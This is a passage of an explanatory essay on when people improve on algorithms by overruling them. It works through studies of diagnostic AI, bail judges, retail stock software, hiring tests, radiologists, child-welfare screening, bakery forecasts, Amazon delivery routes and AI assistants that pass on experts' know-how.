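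Kahneman and Klein's second condition may help explain why experienced doctors miss so much. If the man with diabetes comes back in three months with his blood sugar still high, his doctor concludes that the dose was too low and never learns about the insurance. In 2013 the US Department of Veterans Affairs began supplying the missing feedback at two sites. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes how patients recorded their appointments and doctors received regular reports, with examples of hints they had followed up or missed.

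### A system that can ask questions

Meehl's formulas worked from a fixed list of facts, so they could not take account of a broken leg if it wasn't on the list. Newer systems can ask for more information. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a comparison of doctors with MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of physicians who question one another's ideas. The doctors and the system began each case with a short description of the patient. They could then ask questions and order tests until they were ready to give a diagnosis.

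On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it chose cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests.

The physicians worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or whole teams, which the study did not include, would normally handle such difficult cases. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model, since GPT-5 with a short prompt and no panel scored 78.9% on the journal cases. The emergency results are more relevant to everyday practice, and the gap there is still very large. Dawes' formula, half a century earlier, added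 up three facts about each student. A machine can now also do better than generalists at deciding which facts to look for, at least when those facts are in a file.

The patients in this test were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, had the full write-up of the case and revealed a finding only when asked for it. At first it answered "not available" when the write-up didn't cover a question, but this showed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. The researchers therefore had it invent a realistic answer that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged only eight as possible problems.

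This is a sensible way to test diagnosis, but it can't test whether anyone would discover something missing from the write-up. Suppose the Gatekeeper played the old man on the ward and the system asked who was at home. The Gatekeeper would answer from the file that he lives with his wife, whereas the real man would have said that she died in March. If that detail weren't in the file, the Gatekeeper would make up an answer typical of a man his age.

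The physicians had the same restriction. They couldn't see the patient's colour or hear the hesitation in his voice, so the test removed whatever advantage they get from being in the room. It is unclear how large that advantage is, and Weiner's actors are a reason not to assume that it is large. Much of what matters may come up in conversation. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, specialists recalled 25 cases in which they had taken a patient's circumstances into account. Something said in conversation had alerted them in 72% of these cases, and a non-verbal sign in only 12%. Doctors may remember words better than non-verbal signs, but a system that asks every patient about money and who is at home could plausibly detect more than a hurried doctor does.

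Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that included actual emergency cases. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, though it relied on what people had written down. In one case, it correctly identified a possible inflammation of the heart caused by the patient's lupus, an autoimmune disease listed in the records.

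Microsoft plans a trial at the same Boston hospital in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, alongside their normal treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Patients could tell the system about personal circumstances, such as the death of a wife, if it asked.

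## What happens when people overrule algorithms

When the Boston researchers compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with the doctors' decisions, they will see how patients fared under the treatment their doctors chose, but not how the same patients would have fared if the doctors had followed the system. Similarly, if the nurse in the invented ward keeps the old man in until Thursday and he does well, nobody learns whether he would have managed at home from Tuesday.

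### The missing half of the evidence

The problem is especially bad with bail, because jail prevents the behaviour the judge is trying to predict. A defendant in a cell can't miss a court date, so the records never show whether the judge was right to keep him there. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone sees.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 800 of the same 1,000 defendants to release. They agree on 700, and 98 of these later commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. The judge also releases 100 people whom the algorithm would have jailed, and 30 of them commit misconduct. In total, 128 of the 800 people she releases commit misconduct, or 16%.

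The algorithm would have released 100 other people in their place, but the judge jailed them. If 20 of them would have committed misconduct if released, the algorithm's total would be 118, and her overrides did harm. If 40 would have, its total would be 138, and her overrides helped. The court records are consistent with both cases because these people were in jail.

If a judge jailed defendants because she had noticed something worrying, they were more dangerous than their risk scores suggested. Researchers therefore can't assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. That would mean assuming that the judge knew nothing useful, and whether she knew anything useful is what they want to find out.

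In many courts, defendants get whichever judge happens to be on shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people a strict judge jails might have behaved if released.

### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this idea to study 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, with data on 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court, and separately on the risk of a new arrest, based on facts such as age and criminal history. It recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest.

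The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing. Its recommendations still influenced them, since release rates dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed to jail. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, possibly because a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge.

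A judge might overrule the software because she wants to jail fewer people, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of her discretion is then

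M − A(r)

where r is her release rate, M is the share of the people she released who committed misconduct, and A(r) is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency gets zero. A positive result means that her choices did harm.

In the invented example, r is 80% and M is 16%, but A(r) is unknown because our judge jailed 100 of the 800 defendants the algorithm would have released. Suppose the other judges see similar defendants. Our judge releases 87.5% of the defendants the algorithm would release, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient colleague releases 97.5% of the same group, and 14.6% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points gives an estimate for A(r) of 14.75%, the misconduct rate if a judge released the whole group. On that estimate,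 our judge's discretion raised misconduct by 1.25 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges, at a range of risk scores. Many judges released nearly all low-risk defendants, so the lines didn't have to extend far beyond the data. Without the near-random assignment, they could only have considered the extremes, in which all or none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

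They used it to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and say that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

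The comparison with chance is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40% of the judges to nearly all of them. The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%.

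The working paper also estimates that if the city had released everyone, 14.7% would have committed misconduct, or about 147 of every 1,000 defendants. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 132 of every 1,000 defendants. By this estimate, jail prevented some misconduct, even though the rate among the people released was higher than it would have been if everyone had been released.

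The judges might have had aims other than reducing misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might still release a mother so that her children have someone at home. Angelova and colleagues tested several such possibilities and got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so a preference for racial fairness doesn't explain the poor results either. In groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. None of these tests isolates mercy towards parents, but it would have to be very common to account for the gap between the judges and the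 algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

Some of the variation between judges was real skill. A judge's performance relative to the algorithm in the first half of her cases predicted her relative performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience made no detectable difference, as one might expect in a job without the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

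The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. Following either model would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate. But the better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges departed from their usual patterns in response to useful information, while the other judges' departures only added noise.

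This comparison is partly circular because the researchers sorted the judges by their misconduct rates. A judge who was merely lucky could land in the better group and also appear to beat her model. The researchers also put a judge in the better group unless they were at least 90% sure that she did worse than the algorithm, so that group probably includes some judges who did worse. The differences persisted, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation.

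The judges had little chance to observe defendants, because they usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Most of what they knew came from a written report, which included private information in the sense of facts that the software didn't use. The worse judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was very informative about risk. They were more willing to release people about whom a court officer had noted a specific danger, such as a threat to a witness, though these warnings did predict misconduct.

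The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the extra caution did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people they released.

The better judges also set money bail less often and were 9 percentage points more likely to require treatment or other conditions related to drugs and alcohol. This makes it harder to credit them with better predictions. If treatment helps people stay out of trouble, these judges may have prevented some misconduct instead of predicting it. An algorithm that chooses only between release and jail can't do that, so part of the judges' advantage may come from having more options and using them well.

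### Obeying half the overrides

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes if an organisation follows people's overrides in some places and ignores them in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such a test at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's software predicted demand for each part in each shop, using data such as local car registrations and the weather, and flagged slow sellers for removal. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides on more than 30,000 products in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random.

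Shops that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit, but the effect depended on how long a part had been on the market. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

The buyers had information about new parts that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. Manufacturers therefore know which new parts are failing long before independent shops have any sales data. Buyers told the researchers that they often heard this news in conversation with suppliers. These conversations added little for a part like a ten-year-old brake pad, because the software already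 had plenty of sales data for it.

This is good evidence that local knowledge can be worth money, because the company randomised the treatment and measured the result in profit. The explanation that the suppliers' gossip caused the gain comes from interviews, and the experiment doesn't prove it. The software may instead have been so bad at forecasting new products that a sensible guess would have beaten it.

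In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe their study, also at a car-parts retailer, which found a similar pattern. Managers changed 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category. Changes they probably shouldn't have made accounted for 38% of all decisions, or roughly four in five of their overrides. Their judgement was more useful for new products and those with volatile demand. They overruled the software somewhat more often in those cases, so they had some idea of where it was weak, but they also overruled it elsewhere.

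### Managers who ignore a job test

Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so studies of hiring have the same missing outcomes as studies of bail. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) compares managers with one another at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. A manager makes an exception when she hires someone who scored poorly while a better-scoring applicant is available. If managers make exceptions because they know something useful about applicants, those who make the most exceptions should end up with better staff.

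Among managers with similar pools of applicants, the more often a manager appeared to overrule the test, the worse their hires were on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. An average can still hide some good exceptions, as it did with the car parts.

The managers were not randomly assigned a tendency to make exceptions, so there are other possible explanations. A shop with a bad reputation might lose its best applicants to other employers, so its manager would have to hire weaker ones, who also leave sooner. She would appear to make many exceptions and choose badly, even if her judgement was sound.

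The study's main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. An employer with high turnover cares about that, but a manager may have reasons to prefer an excellent worker who will leave after a year to a mediocre one who will stay for three.

### Radiologists who counted the same shadow twice

People can also fail to benefit from a good algorithm without rejecting it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. In some cases the radiologists saw only the image, and in others they also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

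The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history did. This suggests that the radiologists could make good use of information the AI lacked, but combined it badly with the AI's predictions. They did adjust their assessments towards those predictions, which improved their accuracy when the predictions were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

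Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with a formula. In a simplified form, it is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common such a prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. An ideal reasoner gives both sources full weight (b and d are both 1) and counts only what the AI adds to what she has already seen.

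Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on a lung and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI has detected the same shadow, and its prediction is four times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it. If the AI has picked up nothing else, she should stay at 80%. If she treats its prediction as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice and raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

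The radiologists double-counted evidence in this way, and they also gave the AI too little weight. If b is 0.5, the radiologist in the example multiplies her odds by two and arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%. That is too confident if the AI relied only on the same shadow, but too cautious if it used separate evidence of the same strength, which would justify 94%. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, still leave its advice helpful on balance. Double counting, however, can make a radiologist do worse with the advice than without it.

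Their results fit the theorem mentioned earlier, that advice can't harm a person who knows how her own information and the system's output are related. Radiologists evidently don't know how the two are related, even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output.

The measure of accuracy may somewhat overstate the value of the clinical history. The researchers couldn't check most of the diagnoses directly, so they compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists. This gave them a standard for every patient, including those whose own doctors had never followed up. But the specialists had also seen the history, so giving it to a radiologist would tend to bring her closer to their opinion, even if it had misled them all. The AI was also a fairly old academic model that used only images, so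 radiologists might have less to add to a current system with access to the history.

### When the score itself is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusual test of what happens when people overrule an algorithm. Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The score estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the estimated risk of removal is very high, a screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

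For a while, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software displayed the wrong score for some families. Causing such errors on purpose would be unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to study these afterwards. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and examined how the screeners had responded, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction.

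The screeners caught many scores that were too low. When the display showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families that the software flagged for near-automatic investigation, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

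The screeners could still listen to the caller and look up the county's records, which often contained the correct facts. Someone who sees three earlier reports on one screen has good reason to doubt a low score on another. The study is strong evidence that people can catch a faulty input if they can see the original data, but weaker evidence that they could improve on the software when it was working. The screeners had also learned the job before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would check as carefully.

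A "correct" score here means only the score the model should have displayed. To find out whether the screeners' decisions were good, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after an investigation. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners were right to worry. But opening a case is another official's judgement, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families the screeners screened out.

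Racial disparity was also a concern in Allegheny. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that following the software alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers' own decisions. The finding held when the county supplied updated data. *Better Together?* (2025) seems to find the reverse. In its field experiment on a child-protection risk score, giving workers access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

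The two results are compatible because one compares workers using the software with the software alone, and the other compares them with workers alone. Suppose the gap between a county's investigation rates for Black and white children is 10 percentage points when workers decide alone, 12 when the software decides alone and 6 when workers use the software. Both results then hold, because the gap is smallest when workers use the software. Neither result shows which children needed an investigation, so a smaller gap could come from better decisions or from different mistakes.

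### Bread that nobody forecast

*Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) covers more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months. Staff quickly came to rely on an AI system's sales forecasts, and errors fell. When they overruled the system, their forecasts were less accurate on average, so by that measure the company should have stopped them from doing so.

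But the forecasts also fell over time, and sales fell with them. The system was meant to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction. Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest error doesn't always give the best result for the business.

Overriding a forecast can make it less accurate but increase profit. Suppose a loaf costs €1 to make and sells for €4, and unsold loaves are worthless. On any day, 80, 100 or 120 customers are equally likely to want one. The forecast with the smallest average error is 100 loaves, which is wrong by about 13 on average. If the baker raises it to 120, the average error rises to 20. But if she bakes 100 loaves, she sells about 93 on average and makes a profit of about €273, whereas if she bakes 120, she sells 100 on average and makes €280.

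If the bakery judges forecasts by recorded sales, it also has a selective labels problem because, as at the cookie shop, nobody counts the customers who leave without buying. If 120 people each want a loaf and the shop has baked 100, the till records 100 sales and a forecast of 100 looks perfect. This may not have happened at the bakery in the study, but an evaluator would have to rule it out before blaming the bakers for their errors.

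In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) asked why bakers overrule such forecasts. They combined data on almost a million decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews. The bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, partly because they used information from their senses and surroundings that the system ignored. They also had motives that went against economic efficiency but were central to their craft. A baker might think that a good bakery shouldn't have empty shelves at four in the afternoon. We can't tell from these reasons whether the bakers' decisions sold more bread, and some bakers may not have been trying to sell more.

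### Mistakes and other goals

The settings differ most in what the person could know and in how well anyone could check the result.

| Setting | What the person knew that the system didn't | How well researchers measured the outcome | Did overrides help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Facts in a report that the score ignored | Directly for released defendants, by estimate for the rest | Yes for about 10% of judges, no for 90% |
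| Car parts | Suppliers' news about new products | Well, as profit in a randomised trial | No overall, but yes for growing products |
| Hiring | Impressions of applicants | Partly, by how long hires stayed | Not on average |
| Chest X-rays | Clinical history | Against five specialists' opinions | Not tested directly; AI advice brought no average gain |
| Child welfare | The call and the correct records | Weakly, by other officials' decisions | Probably, when the score was too low |
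| Bakeries | What they saw, smelled and felt | As forecast error, which ignores lost sales | They raised error; the effect on profit is unclear |

Overrides did best where people had a specific source of facts that the system lacked, such as a supplier or an undamaged record, and worst where they interpreted mostly the same facts differently. Large samples of ordinary forecasts show a similar pattern. Researchers at KLU, a logistics university in Hamburg, and in Eindhoven analysed 30 million forecasts for a European grocery retailer. KLU's *Trust the machine!* reports that planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, partly because they were too optimistic.

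The bakeries are the clearest case of a score that leaves out something valuable. A missing goal is a much weaker explanation in the car-parts experiment, because the company scored the buyers on profit, which it was their job to increase. Anyone who defends poor overrides by citing another goal should be able to name that goal and give some evidence that people were pursuing it.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, tested such an explanation at Zara, the Spanish clothing chain. In a 2008 trial, software for pricing clearance sales had raised revenue by almost 6%, but when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. Under the old system they had watched how long stock would take to run out, and they were more likely to ignore the software when that time was longer. One possible, sympathetic explanation is that they wanted to clear the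 shops for the next season, a goal that revenue doesn't measure.

The managers' later behaviour suggests much of their overruling was habit. Zara first changed the display to show the revenue measure the software was designed to increase, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. After both changes, managers of franchised shops followed the recommendations about 56% of the time, up from 46%, and overall revenue rose. Managers who had knowingly put something else ahead of revenue would have had little reason to change their minds when they understood the revenue figure better.

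The overrides at the car-parts retailer in FM magazine's account are harder to judge. The retailer supplied both its own shops and independent ones. When managers overruled the software, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for the company's shops and 37% of the time for independent shops. The independent owners worried about tying up cash in parts and suspected that the software was a way of selling them more. Choi and colleagues count these overrides as bad decisions because the parts would probably have sold. But a small shop can run out of cash while it waits for a part to sell, so an owner with wages to pay might have been better off with less stock.

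## How far the missing knowledge can be recorded or learned

A shop owner might turn down parts because she has wages to pay on Friday, a fact the retailer's software has no record of. But she could tell the retailer in one sentence, and the software could then take her cash into account. The argument for discretion therefore also needs its fourth premise, that nobody can record what practitioners know, or get a system to learn it, at acceptable cost.

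An organisation can try to capture this knowledge in three ways. It can record the missing fact, as when a nurse enters the death of the old man's wife. It can ask experts how they decide, as the researchers who interviewed neonatal nurses did. Or it can collect examples of what experts do and have a program infer the knowledge from them.

Facts that last often take little time to record. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records, knowing who had nobody at home let the hospital visit 60 of the patients who were going to return instead of about 20. If asking takes a minute per patient, nurses would spend about 17 hours on this. Asking about relatives' health on each day of a five-day stay would take them about 83 hours.

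### What delivery drivers know

Amazon's delivery vans make around 150 stops on a typical route. Software orders the stops, but drivers often change the order. *Just Passing Through* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun) quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) adds that drivers like to repeat familiar routes, which may not benefit anyone else.

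In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest to see whether programs could learn from what delivery drivers did. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, describe the aim as capturing experienced drivers' tacit knowledge, although drivers could easily put into words much of the local knowledge that Amazon lists. Amazon released 6,112 routes that its drivers took in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. The data included the packages, the approximate location of each stop, the travel times between stops and the order in which the driver visited them. Amazon also rated each route as high, medium or low quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Contestants had to write programs that predicted the order of stops on about 3,000 other routes, all rated high quality.

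Routing programs normally look for the quickest route. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), Cook and colleagues calculated the quickest alternative to 1,107 of the high-quality routes. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, with about 3 hours 24 minutes of travel instead of 3 hours 1 minute. They may have had easier parking or fewer awkward turns, but nobody drove the quickest routes, so the data can't show whether the drivers' routes were better.

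The organisers scored each prediction by how much it differed from the order the driver had followed, so a perfect match scored 0. They multiplied two measures of the difference, one based only on the positions of the stops in the two orders and the other also using the travel times between stops. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore raised the score much less than visiting a whole neighbourhood at the wrong point in the route.

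Cook's team won $100,000 with a score of 0.0248. A team from MIT came second with 0.0353, and researchers from Montreal and New South Wales came third with 0.0391.

### How the winners predicted the routes

The winning program did not use a neural network and took less than two minutes to extract the necessary information from the 6,112 routes. Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, with about seven stops each on a typical route. Cook and colleagues noticed that drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, so they made this a constraint.

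To predict the order of the zones, the program searched the earlier routes from the same depot for one that shared many zones with the new route. If the driver on that route had visited one zone before another, the program favoured the same order. It also used a pattern in the zones' names. Drivers often went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D and came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, like someone mowing a lawn.

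The program then looked for a quick route that broke few of these constraints. Starting from a rough route, it repeatedly cut three or four links between stops and reconnected the pieces, keeping a change only if the route became quicker and the violations got no worse. It compared the resulting routes by

total = travel time in seconds + 1,500 × penalty

A minor violation had a penalty of 1, so it counted as much as 25 minutes of extra driving. Cook and colleagues later improved the program and tested it and several simpler methods on the 1,107 high-quality routes.

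| Order of stops | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.915 |
| Quickest route | 0.070 |
| Quickest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| Improved winning program | 0.020 |
| The driver's order of zones, with a computed order inside each zone | 0.005 |
| The driver's exact order | 0 |

The order of the zones accounts for nearly all the difference between the quickest route and the driver's. A program that predicted this order correctly could score almost perfectly without any information about parking at a particular address. The contestants could hardly have learned such details, because few streets appeared in more than one route.

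Wu and colleagues, who work for Amazon's computing business, scored 0.0374 with a program that learned which zone names tend to follow one another. It treated zones with the same name as the same zone, even when one was in Los Angeles and the other in Seattle. Training it separately for each location made little difference. Knowledge of Los Angeles streets should be useless in Seattle, so the program had probably learned mostly something other than local knowledge.

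The routing method may have learned Amazon's own planning. Amazon devised the zones, and drivers start from a route that its software computes. Cook and colleagues warn that they can't tell how far their method recovers the drivers' choices and how far the company's plan, because Amazon did not release the computed routes. Even with those routes, researchers would see only that a driver had moved a stop, not whether she did it to find a parking space or to buy a coffee.

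*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) derives readable rules from the same data. These rules predict new routes better than a model that learns only the cost of travelling between each pair of places. People can check readable rules more easily than the numbers inside a neural network, but the rules describe what drivers do without explaining why they do it.

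A program that imitates drivers also copies their lapses. By the researchers' estimates, the drivers' 1,107 routes missed 647 delivery times. When Cook and colleagues made their program respect the delivery times, its score worsened from about 0.020 to 0.021. A program would have scored worse for being more punctual than the drivers.

### Parking places at four million addresses

Amazon has since recorded some of the drivers' knowledge more directly. In 2025 it announced Wellspring, a mapping system that combines satellite and street images, building outlines, customers' instructions and data from past deliveries. The system locates entrances and mailrooms partly by analysing photographs drivers take as proof of delivery. Amazon began testing it in the United States in October 2024. It matched 2.8 million flats to the right buildings in more than 14,000 complexes, and identified convenient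 parking at 4 million addresses.

A large company can record much of what drivers know about places without interviewing them. Many drivers had presumably worked out where to stop outside a particular block of flats, and a new driver can now look it up. Amazon's announcement gives no error rate and no figure for the time the system saves. A map of good parking places can't show whether a skip is blocking one of them this morning.

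Fixing some bad routes takes no local knowledge. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) reports that language models accurately spotted computed routes that crossed parks or water. Anyone looking at a map would notice this at once, as a driver would.

A company can also leave the knowledge with its drivers. The delivery firm in *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), which has more than 2,000 delivery centres, gives each driver an exclusive area, partly according to how well the driver knows it. The drivers then choose their own routes. The firm therefore doesn't have to record what they know, but it loses that knowledge when they leave.

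### Learning from good customer-support agents

Customer-support agents leave a transcript of every conversation, which is a fuller record than the locations and times that drivers mostly leave. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents at a large business-software company. The company gradually gave them an assistant built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore.

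Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. New agents who used it performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant may have passed on the habits of the best agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. So they had apparently learned something from it. But the assistant also improved agents' English, which could explain part of the gain without any transfer of know-how about the product.

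The benefit was largest for moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle common ones, and the assistant might have too few examples of very rare ones to suggest anything. It may therefore be unable to pass on what veterans know about a fault that only two of them have seen.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, had a less favourable result. AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Chats in the first study were longer and more technical, which may explain the difference. An assistant may also pass on a good agent's manner more easily than her ability to solve problems.

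### Explaining experts to novices

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could put experts' knowledge into words that beginners could use, which an assistant that suggests the next reply doesn't have to do. They used short online conversations between maths tutors and pupils in the first five years of school, each ending with a pupil's mistake. One pupil, for example, thought that someone with four cookies would have ten left after eating three. Each mistake had one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert.

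An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps, each with a menu of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. Its eight steps included acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking a guiding question and encouraging another attempt.

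The researchers then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths and gave them different guidance, or none. Each person replied to five mistakes, and the researchers kept the replies of the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were, and the researchers compared the average ratings with GPT-4o's ratings of the expert's reply to the same mistake.

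| Guidance for the novices | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 lower |
| GPT-4o's steps, inferred from conversations | 0.09 higher |

The steps inferred from conversations worked significantly better than those from the interviews. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. However, the advantage was mainly that replies were more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of replies from novices with these steps opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% when GPT-4o wrote the guidance without the conversations.

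Expert teachers can probably put "praise the effort first" into words. The interview guidance did include encouraging the pupil, but only as one option in a long list. The novices may have found eight direct instructions easier to follow than three abstract categories. A fairer comparison would have used equally direct instructions written from the interviews.

Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies itself, using various kinds of guidance. Replies based on general teaching tips from two university websites scored about as well overall as replies based on the steps inferred from conversations. But the conversation-based replies scored higher for usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so the model had extracted something about teaching maths as well as a kind tone. An older, weaker model couldn't do this, and the steps it inferred were worse than the experts' own.

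Eight experienced tutors mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, though less closely on usefulness than on caring. The children never saw the new replies, so the study doesn't show that anyone would have learned more maths. It does suggest that an organisation with a few hundred good examples can cheaply get usable training material from them.

### Standards that don't fit into a checklist

Tutors' replies are fairly easy to describe, but people also make judgements that are harder to explain, such as whether a story is gripping. Spangher and colleagues divided the criteria people state for such judgements into verifiable ones, which a program can check, and articulable ones, which people can only describe in words. For a change to some software, whether it makes a failing test pass is verifiable, and whether it has a single purpose is articulable. Any part of the judgements that the trained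 model predicts but neither kind of criterion accounts for may be tacit.

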